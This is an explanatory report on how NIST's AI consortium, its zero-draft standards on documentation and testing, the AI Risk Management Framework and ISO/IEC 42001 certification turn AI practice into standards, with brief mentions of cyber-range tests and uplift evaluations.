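# Turning safe and trustworthy AI practice into industry standards

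## What the 2023 notice asked for and what became of the consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. It is part of the Department of Commerce and describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency". Since 2023 it has been trying to help the AI industry turn good safety practice into shared standards, partly through a consortium of companies, universities, non-profit groups and public bodies. The consortium's founding document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), is a two-page notice of 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It lists nine tasks for the consortium, the first of which is to produce "guidelines, tools, methods, protocols and best practices to facilitate the evolution of industry standards" for building and deploying AI in a safe, secure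 and trustworthy way.

The list covers different kinds of work. Guidelines are advice on what to do. Tools are mostly software, such as programs that run tests on a model. Methods are ways of measuring something, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions. Protocols fix the steps of a test so that two laboratories can compare their results. Best practices are habits that some developers already have and others could copy. The deliberately modest phrase "facilitate the evolution" leaves the standards themselves to industry. The task also covers deployment, so it concerns a bank that buys an AI system as well as the company that trained the model.

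### Practice, guidance, standard and law

Model cards show how a practice differs from guidance. Many developers publish a model card, a short document on what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. This is a practice because each developer decides what goes into its own card. A NIST template for model cards would be guidance, meaning voluntary advice that one body publishes without a consensus vote.

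A standard needs more agreement, because the members of a recognised body must reach consensus before the body approves it. The resulting document gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. A company that wants to be certified to it will normally have to work out what technical documentation its users, partners and supervisory authorities need, and then supply it. Certification is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act is a law that requires most providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation.

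The same table of test results could appear in all four documents, but the documents differ in who decided it should be there and what happens to a developer who leaves it out. Nobody can penalise a gap in a voluntary model card. An auditor can refuse a certificate over a gap in the documents a standard requires, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks the law.

In the United States, standards are voluntary and the private sector leads their development. Congress wrote that preference into NIST's statute. The text, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 7*, directs NIST to coordinate how federal agencies use private-sector standards, with an emphasis on those from "private, consensus organizations". NIST staff can therefore propose a standard, support it with measurements and argue for it in committee, but they cannot enact it. A standard becomes compulsory only when a legislature, a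 regulator or a customer writes it into a law, a rule or a contract.

NIST planned early on to go as far as this arrangement allows. Taylor's workshop slides on the new institute, *US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, listed "draft standards" among the consortium's example activities, along with shared guidance and scientific collaborations.

### How the consortium works

Organisations that wanted to join had to send NIST a letter of interest stating what role they would play, what expertise they would bring and which products, data or other technical capabilities they would use. NIST took complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and asked each organisation it selected to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the usual contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under a CRADA, the two pool staff, equipment and data,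 but the government does not pay the partner. NIST may use a separate agreement to admit organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA.

Members contribute in kind. In 2023, NIST asked for expertise in 17 areas, including AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do), red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), psychometrics and economic analysis. It also asked for models, data, infrastructure, and space for visiting researchers and conferences.

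Many more organisations applied than got in. NIST had received over 600 letters of interest by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* reported an initial intake of 200 organisations, including Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) reported more than 280 members by June 2024, and NIST counted more than 290 that December. In 2026 NIST again gave the figure as "more than 280".

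The consortium divided its work among five groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Members could join several groups, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source organisation, had people in all five. Tabassi said the groups were meant to carry out parts of the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023, so from the start the consortium served a government programme as well as a standards objective.

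Members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* names three pieces of work that they presented:

- findings on a voluntary reporting template, which organisations could use to share how they manage the risks of generative AI;
- ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering the model's capabilities, the threats to model and the design of the evaluation;
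- an assessment of the safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service.

None of these was a draft standard. The reporting template came closest to the first task, since a standards body can turn a common form into a requirement. It is hard to say how much else the groups achieved. NIST promised in the 2023 notice that the work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found in 2026 that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The plenary release is a partial exception, but it names topics and gives hardly any results.

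### From the executive order to the 2026 notice

Biden's order had directed NIST to develop a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, guidance on authenticating digital content, benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and testing environments. NIST (2023) called the consortium and its parent body, the new US AI Safety Institute, "central to those efforts". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, six days before the last deadline Tabassi listed, and on 23 January signed a new order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI.

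NIST changed the members' agreements soon afterwards. According to a WIRED story that also ran in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped a passage on tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic material, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that this raised a question about how far the administration's priorities might shape how NIST studies and evaluates powerful models.

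In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. By March 2026, according to a presentation by NIST (2026), its focus areas included the spread of AI through the US economy, competition with China and the secure deployment of American systems. The consortium was quiet through this period. At the end of 2024 NIST had expected to take new applications in 2025, but it did not publicly call for members until 2026. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 revived the group by calling for it to help build a measurement science for AI.

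On 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) issued a successor notice (91 FR 32007), which renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revised the scope of its research and invited new members. The central aim in 2023 had been to find well-tested ways of measuring and managing AI that would work at scale and across different systems, and so to encourage the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The new notice kept most of that aim but referred only to "the development and use of AI". NIST's accompanying release added the aims of AI-enabled science, wider use of American AI technology and an ecosystem for evaluating AI.

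Six task groups now do the work:

- **AI TEVV Zero Draft** covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and prepares preliminary drafts for the private-sector standards process.
- **AI Documentation Cards** writes templates for documenting datasets, models, AI systems and tests.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
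- **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** supports a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- **BENGAL** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models.
- **Chemical and Biological Security** is a group from the earlier consortium that NIST is restarting.

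NIST also named wider focus areas. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), they include healthcare, energy, cybersecurity, privacy engineering, post-deployment monitoring and authenticating digital content. The last of these had disappeared from the members' agreement a year earlier. The comparison below roughly matches the nine tasks of 2023 with these groups and areas by subject.

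| Task in 2023 | Nearest counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, tools and practices that can grow into industry standards | AI TEVV Zero Draft and AI Documentation Cards groups |
| Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities, especially harmful ones | Evaluation Methods and Chemical and Biological Security groups |
| Secure development practices for generative AI | BENGAL in part; cybersecurity focus area |
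| Testing environments | None evident |
| Red-teaming and privacy-preserving machine learning | Privacy engineering focus area; no red-teaming group |
| Authentication of digital content | Focus area of the same name |
| Workforce skills | An area of expertise that NIST still seeks |
| How people understand and engage with AI | Annotation group, in part |
| Dependencies among the organisations that build and use AI | None evident |

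The first task therefore survives in substance, but when NIST explains the change in the summary of the 2026 notice and in the release, it does not repeat the phrase about the evolution of industry standards. The closest wording is in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* of July 2026, which lists "standards development" among aims that also include innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption".

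### A retreat from safety, or the same work under another name

Journalists who covered the renaming mostly read it as a retreat. FedScoop described a continuing trend away from safety, and MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members* put the loss of the word "safety" in its headline. NIST says the group has grown. In May it wrote that the consortium would continue "some" of its previous work, and by July its FAQ said "much" instead.

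The list of expertise NIST asks of members is better evidence than the title, but its vocabulary has changed too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official documents other than statutes. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. Agencies need not rewrite earlier documents, so some NIST titles now use "AI" and others use "SI".

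With that substitution made, the 2023 list can easily be compared with the one on the joining page that NIST updated in October 2026, which has 11 areas instead of 17. NIST dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and added security vulnerabilities. It kept data documentation, metrology, governance, explainability and TEVV. The critics are right that NIST has removed safety as a stated purpose and stopped asking for several of the skills that go with it. However, the chemical and biological group's work is safety work by any ordinary meaning of the term, and so is much of BENGAL's programme.

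On the first task, the consortium is closer to standards than it was under its old name. None of its five groups in 2024 had a draft standard as its stated product, but one of the six groups in 2026, the TEVV group, does. That group's stated purpose is to help people determine whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A system can meet both tests and still harm people its designers never considered, so whether the result is a safety standard will depend on what the drafters count as a requirement.

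NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. Organisations outside the United States may also apply. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment to their CRADA. The amendment limits members to one set statement about the consortium, consisting of a description of the collaboration and a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products. Members may also repost NIST's announcements. Anyone planning an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance.

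Part of this is sensible, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a seal of approval, but a rule against false endorsement would not need to cover opinion articles. NIST has also dropped its promise of openness. In its 2023 notice, it called the work "open and transparent" and a "hub for interested parties". The version of that sentence on its joining page keeps the hub but omits "open and transparent". Members receive the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. Outsiders who want to follow the consortium's work on standards have to rely on the drafts and guidance NIST chooses to publish.

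## Writing guidance that can become a standard

Not every practice is ready to become a standard, so NIST starts by choosing topics. Together with companies, researchers and other interested groups it has sorted the needs into three levels. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation of March 2026, gives examples of each:

- **Urgently needed and ready for standardisation:** terminology, TEVV methods and metrics, security and privacy, and transparency between AI actors, such as what a developer discloses to a company that buys its model.
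- **Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity:** energy use, datasets for testing, and conformity assessment, which means checking by audit, test or certification that someone meets a standard.
- **Needed, but requiring significant foundational work:** interpretability, explainability, and the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making.

In January NIST (2026) had also counted risk-based management and training data practices among the urgent topics.

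Public documentation of models, a form of transparency between AI actors, is ready to be standardized. Developers have published model cards for years, so a committee can compare their existing practices. A committee on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, would have much less to work with, because researchers have not agreed on how to tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one.

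Timing matters because standards are slow to change. Once a committee adds a test method to a standard, auditors add it to their checklists, buyers write it into contracts, and replacing it requires going through the consensus process again. Suppose a committee had standardised a benchmark whose questions later leaked into models' training data. Models would score well by reproducing the answers, and companies would keep reporting the score because the standard required it. NIST still lists how evaluators can determine the extent of overlap between test questions and training data as an open question about AI measurement.

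Waiting also causes problems, because companies develop their own forms and tests, which buyers cannot compare, and the committee ends up describing outdated technology. NIST's slides list "trailing the technology" as one way AI standards differ from many others. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, said in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). By then companies were already adopting AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own.

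Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers let a model attack, show how quickly a test can become outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended range run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. Conditions favoured the models, since nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. Even so, a standard that had named the small network in April as its test of dangerous hacking ability would probably have been useless for comparing the leading models by December. Guidance is easier to keep current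 because one agency can rewrite it without a vote.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's main AI guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. Map covers a system's purpose and setting, including the people it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks found in mapping. Manage covers prioritising and treating those risks, and responding when something goes wrong.

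NIST splits these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of a result the organisation should achieve. Under Measure 2.1, for instance, an organisation documents its test sets, metrics and details of its testing tools.

Tansy is an invented language model that summarises letters of complaint. Its developer, a small company, could satisfy Measure 2.1 with a two-page record. The record would identify the 2,000 letters in the test set, define the metric (perhaps the share of summaries that contain a fact missing from the letter), list the software, prompts and settings, and state whether people or another model did the grading.

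Measure 2.1 does not specify how many letters are enough, whether the developer must keep them out of the training data, or what error rate is too high. A company that tested its model on 50 letters and found invented facts in a third of the summaries could satisfy it equally well by documenting that result. Throughout the framework, NIST leaves test methods and pass marks to the user. This is reasonable, because the same error rate might be harmless in a tool that sorts film reviews and unacceptable in one that summarises medical notes. But a company's statement that it follows the AI RMF is therefore little evidence of how well its system works. Measure 2.1 also does not require publication, so Tansy's record could stay in the company's files.

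Organisations adapt the framework through profiles, which apply it to one technology or setting. The generative AI companion that Biden's order called for came out in July 2024 as a profile covering 12 risks, with more than 200 suggested actions. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Some standards committees already cite the framework, and NIST has published mappings between it and several international standards.

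The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST does not appear to have published a revision by early December 2026, and its March slides still quoted version 1.0. The revision could go beyond wording, because one of the six categories under govern concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and a subcategory under measure covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Organisations that adopt the framework now may later see parts of it removed, though the documentation subcategories would probably survive.

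### From a topic to a zero draft

NIST wrote the AI RMF as guidance that standards committees could borrow from. In March 2025 it announced a more direct route, a pilot project for "zero drafts". A zero draft is a full preliminary draft of a standard that NIST writes with public input and then offers to a standards body.

The project is meant to solve two problems that people kept raising with NIST: AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of people help to write them. It is difficult to fix both, since extra participants tend to slow a committee down. NIST's solution is to gather wide input early, by email, through the consortium and in listening sessions that outside groups host, and then to give the committee a text that is well advanced. NIST sets out the process as follows:

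1. **Topic.** NIST proposes topics and asks which to prioritise and how to scope them. It offered four and chose two, documentation and TEVV. It set aside terminology for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.
2. **Concept paper.** NIST publishes an outline for comment. For documentation, the comment period ran from 12 September to 17 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on standard on documentation* (2025).
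3. **Draft.** NIST turns the outline and the comments into a full text. The documentation draft of July 2026 was the first to get this far, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) noted.
4. **Revision.** NIST takes comments on the draft and revises it, more than once if necessary. It asked for comments on documentation by 16 September 2026.
5. **Submission.** NIST sends the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

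NIST plans to submit both drafts to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in SC 42. SC 42 is the joint subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and it writes most international AI standards. INCITS/AI would have to propose the text and SC 42 would have to accept it before work on an international standard could begin. Once that work began, NIST expects it would contribute heavily but be "just one voice among many".

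Neither draft appears to have reached INCITS/AI by early December 2026. NIST was planning at least one more version of the documentation draft after the September deadline, and the TEVV draft was still an outline at the end of July. The documentation draft took ten months to go from outline to first full draft, longer than the eight months between the two cyber-range results, and it still has to go through the committee. The pilot will have sped up the process only if it saves the committee much time. The case that it has broadened participation is stronger, because anyone can send an email. But people who comment at this stage have no say over later changes unless they have time to join a committee.

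### What the documentation draft requires

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, wrote the draft in the vocabulary of ISO and IEC so that a committee could take it over easily. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Their advice on how to work consists of recommendations: start documenting during design, share the job among the people who know the details, and keep the published version up to date. Even accuracy is a "should". The requirements that someone could check a model card against are in the templates and in the profiles that extend them. (A profile here is a more detailed version of a template, unlike a profile of the AI RMF.)

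The template for models has eight main fields. A "default profile" in an annex, meant to suit many organisations, adds subfields and stricter rules. The last column of the table shows what Tansy's developer might enter, assuming it lets anyone download the model under a licence.

| Field | Template | Default profile | Possible entry for Tansy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Name, version, release date |
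| Intended use | Optional | Recommended | Summarising complaints written in English |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model on set terms | Licence text |
| Design | Optional | Recommended | Type of network, inputs and outputs |
| Training | Optional | Recommended | Sources of the training letters |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended | Share of summaries with invented facts |
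| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended | How the company handles reported errors |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Policies the company followed |

Under the basic template, the developer could claim conformity by publishing little more than Tansy's name and version number, as long as a reader could tell which model the card described. If the developer includes anything else, each field must contain only information that fits its description, and information that fits a field must go there. The developer may therefore omit its test results, but may not put them under another heading.

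The default profile is only slightly stricter. Tansy's card would also need a short description of the model, the card's version number, the licence terms, any attribution the licence requires, and a retirement date if the company had set one. It could still leave out training and evaluation, because a card can conform without its "recommended" fields. Tests by outsiders, robustness results and measures of statistical uncertainty are optional. An analysis of the model's risks is not required, and is recommended only when someone has publicly traced harm to Tansy or a similar model.

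The default profile for datasets is more demanding. If the company published its complaint letters as a dataset for training summarisers, it would have to describe the dataset's contents, explain how it had checked their quality, and disclose any personal information it knew the letters contained. It would also have to analyse the dataset's risks if someone had publicly traced harm to a similar one. The company would then have to tell the public more about the letters than about the model it had trained on them. There seems to be no good reason for that difference, and SC 42 could remove it by applying the dataset rules on evaluation and risk to models.

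One argument for few requirements is that the same template has to fit both a hospital's predictive model and a general chatbot. Another is that developers can ignore a voluntary standard that requires too much. Companies told NIST that a common format would reduce the cost of writing and reading documentation. A common layout would also let buyers search and compare cards with software and notice more easily when one had no evaluation results.

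Others can also raise the minimum later. Any group may write a profile that makes optional fields required, though not the reverse, and a certification scheme may require fields that the template only recommends. Hospitals, for example, could agree on a profile that requires test results. Anyone claiming conformity must state whether they mean the basic template or a particular profile, and buyers will need to check which, because conformity to the basic template guarantees little.

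The draft's narrow scope is more controversial. Amironesei and Dunietz use "model" to mean only the architecture and parameters. If Tansy's developer ran a filter to remove customers' names from the summaries, it would be out of scope, although customers would regard it as part of the product. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) had already narrowed the topic, which originally allowed for whole systems.

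The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, objected that many of AI's most significant risks come from the way components interact. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center found multiple research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to make them a focus of future work. Amironesei and Dunietz consider system-level documentation less mature, and have found no principled way to include some components while excluding others. They leave systems to "future work", so the two sides differ mainly over how much existing work there is to build on and how firmly NIST should commit to continuing it.

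### A testing draft without test methods

The other zero draft, on TEVV, will be a general framework for testing AI systems. An organisation would define its own requirements and objectives, then design tests suited to them within the limits of the available methods. NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, puts specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and some are immature. NIST (2025) invited comments on the outline until 12 September 2025.

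This fits poorly with the three levels of readiness, where NIST counts TEVV methods and metrics among the topics that are ready. Its other publications support the more cautious view. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced NIST's draft guidance in early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's open questions include when evaluators can rely on one language model to grade another. SC 42 already has projects on AI testing, including two documents on red-teaming, and NIST intends its framework to fit around them and avoid duplication.

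A framework of this kind can apply to both a spam filter and an AI agent, and a result like the one on the UK cyber range would not make it obsolete. It may also encourage developers to write down their requirements before testing, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

Products are hard to compare when the framework lets each developer set its own targets. Tansy's developer might require that fewer than 5% of summaries contain invented facts while a rival accepted 30%, and the two could test on different letters, yet both could follow the framework. A buyer would know that each company had tested methodically against its own aims, but not which summariser was better or whether either was good enough.

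NIST has since published more practical advice, though outside the zero-draft project. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft with a four-stage method for building a customised assessment and a worked example. In a "TEVV-Athlon", evaluators put a system through a set of events and use the data to measure the concepts that interest them. Each organisation still sets its own objectives, so the guidance helps with designing tests but does not make the results comparable.

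### Evaluating uplift

NIST is still working out good practice for some tests that bear directly on safety. On 24 November 2026 CAISI (called CAISSI on NIST's recent pages) asked for comments on draft SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. "SI" is the government's new term for AI. Uplift is how much better people perform a task when they have an AI model to help them. In safety work the task might be one step in making a biological weapon, and evaluators want to know how much further a novice gets with the model than without it.

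A common way to measure a model's uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then subtract the success rate without it from the success rate with it. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29 points, so the result is compatible both with a model that gave no help and with one that more than doubled the success rate. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 570 people in each group.

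Sample size is only one of the difficulties. Researchers also have to decide whether the comparison group may use a search engine or an older model, and how much practice participants should have with the new model. The developer may also replace the model before the trial ends. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) covers the methodological challenges of such studies and possible solutions. A standard with a pass mark would need agreement on at least the task, the comparison group and the acceptable margin of error. NIST is taking comments on its draft practices until 22 February 2027.

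## Agreeing on a standard and auditing against it: ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike NIST's guidance, an international standard must win a vote of national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. ISO/IEC 42001 did so in December 2023. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation controls its work with AI. Companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet the standard.

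### From proposal to publication

Countries belong to SC 42 either as participating members, which must vote on its drafts, or as observers. ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, soon after work on 42001 began. The table lists the current rules, from part 1 of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), alongside the dates for 42001, which went through the stages under earlier editions.

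| Stage | What happens | Current period and threshold | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it; two-thirds in favour, and five members must supply experts | Project dates from 26 August 2020 |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No fixed period; consensus within the group | From late 2020 |
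| Committee | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; the chair judges whether there is consensus | Before November 2022 |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks; two-thirds in favour, no more than a quarter against | Draft dated 9 November 2022 |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks; same thresholds | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
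| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | 18 December 2023 |

Before the project began, SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019 and approved a study justifying one in April 2020, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). AI Standards Hub's *Information Technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* gives the start and draft dates in the table, as well as the 2 January 2023 deadline for British readers to comment. According to the dates on the cover of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the final vote lasted two weeks longer than the current rules allow.

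To pass the enquiry and approval votes, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those of countries outside the committee, may be against it. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose SC 42's 31 participating members cast 20 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions, and one of the opponents gives no technical reason. That leaves 20 votes out of 28, or 71%, in favour, which passes the first test. Four countries outside the committee also vote, three for and one against, making the total 23 for and 9 against. The draft fails because 28% of the votes are negative. To pass it, the committee would have to win over one opponent, which would cut the negative share to exactly a quarter, or persuade two to abstain. When few outside countries vote, a draft therefore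 needs the support of about three-quarters of the members, although the first test requires only two-thirds.

ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months from the start of the project to publication, although the minimum voting and comment periods in the current rules add up to only 34 weeks. Most of the time goes on drafting and on responding to every comment, which NIST's zero drafts could shorten. A mature text can also skip stages under the rules. The chair can omit the committee stage if this would not harm consensus, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. With a shortened first ballot, a very well-prepared draft on AI documentation could in theory get through with 20 weeks of voting.

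ISO and IEC also now cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless they grant a single extension of up to a year. The final vote on 42001 opened after more than 37 months, so the standard would probably have needed the extension under these rules.

### Who is in the room

Individual experts write the drafts. National bodies nominate many of them, but ISO expects them to act independently rather than as national delegates. SC 42's chair and secretariat come from the United States, and in November 2024 the conveners of its five numbered working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

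Other organisations take part as liaisons. ISO lists 25 with the fullest status, including the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. They can propose new standards and nominate experts but cannot vote. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, has a more limited status and works with individual working groups.

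Some groups are usually missing from standards work. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) recommended training and funding for people from small and medium-sized companies, universities and civil society, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. It also noted that many researchers who attend AI conferences know little about standards.

Their absence matters because ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets that description, and they consider only views expressed and maintained at minuted meetings. A charity that emails a strong objection but cannot send anyone to the meetings will not delay a draft unless somebody there takes up its case. The leaders have to try to resolve sustained opposition,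 but the draft can still proceed if they fail.

ISO/IEC 42001 is general, as one might expect from this process. It applies to any organisation, whatever its size, and ISO and IEC write in the introduction that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". As with the AI RMF, no single maximum error rate would suit every use, and national bodies can more easily agree that each organisation should set its own limit and keep to it.

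### What the standard requires

The requirements are in seven clauses, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) lays out in the same order as other management system standards, such as those for quality and information security:

- Clause 4, context: the organisation works out its role (developer, provider or user of AI, for example), identifies the laws and expectations that apply to it, and decides which of its activities the management system will cover.
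- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the organisation sets objectives and risk criteria, plans how to assess risks and impacts, and chooses its controls.
- Clause 7, support: it provides resources, competent staff and properly managed documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the assessments and controls it has planned.
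- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors the results, audits itself and reports to management.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and removes their causes.

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. In the risk assessment, an organisation identifies what could help it achieve its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so. It then estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and their likelihood, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The method must be consistent enough that repeated assessments give comparable results.

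The AI system impact assessment focuses on people outside the organisation. It covers the effects of deploying a system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways. Tansy's developer might list as a business risk that the model invents a threat of legal action in a summary and a client complains. In the impact assessment, it would also have to consider the effect on the customer who wrote the letter, and what happens if a client rejects complaints after reading only the summaries. The organisation can use these findings in its risk assessment.

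The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. Annex A has 38 of them, based on the matching guidance headings in a marked-up copy of the final draft from ISO/IEC. They include controls on data quality, event logs, technical documentation, how staff can report concerns, and how responsibilities are divided with suppliers and customers. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38. It decides which controls it needs, compares them with Annex A to check for omissions, and adds its own where the annex falls short.

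The results go into a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Tansy's developer could reasonably exclude the control on suppliers if it built the model and its data entirely in-house. Excluding technical documentation would be much harder to justify for a model it hands to other companies. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains, though the standard sets no maximum for it.

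### Auditing a model card

Suppose Tansy's developer applies for certification and has declared in its statement of applicability that it needs the controls on technical documentation and information for users. Its own procedure requires the product manager to update the model card before each release. An auditor would probably ask for:

- the statement of applicability and the documentation procedure;
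- the current card and its earlier versions;
- the release log and the test records;
- an interview with the product manager.

The auditor picks version 2 of the model, released in March, and finds that the card still describes version 1. The card lists the share of summaries with invented facts as 4%, but the figure in the company's test record for version 2 is 9%. This is a nonconformity, the standard's term for a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor's report would name the requirement, describe the evidence and explain how the evidence shows that the requirement was not met.

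Publishing a correct card fixes the error, but the standard also requires corrective action, which means removing the cause so that the problem does not happen again. The company finds that the product manager was on leave in March and that the release checklist did not mention the card. It changes its release software to block any version without a matching card, checks the cards for its other models and tells its customers about the higher error rate. The auditor can later test the fix by checking the next few releases.

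The audit has improved the documentation, but the model still invents facts in 9% of summaries. The auditor could object to that figure if the company had set a limit of 5% and released the model without following its own rules for exceptions. If the limit was 10%, the release was within the company's rules. The company also does not have to put the card on its website, because it can meet a control on information for users by sending it to customers. A standard based on NIST's documentation draft would help, since the company could adopt it as the required format and the auditor could check the public card against it field by field.

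### How certification works

Certification bodies, not ISO or IEC, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. Most are private companies, and accreditation bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain check that they are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI, including what auditors need to know and how long an audit should take.

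In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors review the organisation's documents and readiness. In the second, they check whether staff work as the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before renewal. It will probably still be valid after its holder has stopped selling most of the models it offered at the time of the audit.

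Certification against 42001 began before the AI-specific rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, were final. SC 42 agreed in late 2022 to hold a ballot on starting 42006, which was still a draft in June 2024. ISO and IEC published it in July 2025, about 19 months after 42001. Amazon Web Services had already announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic in January 2025.

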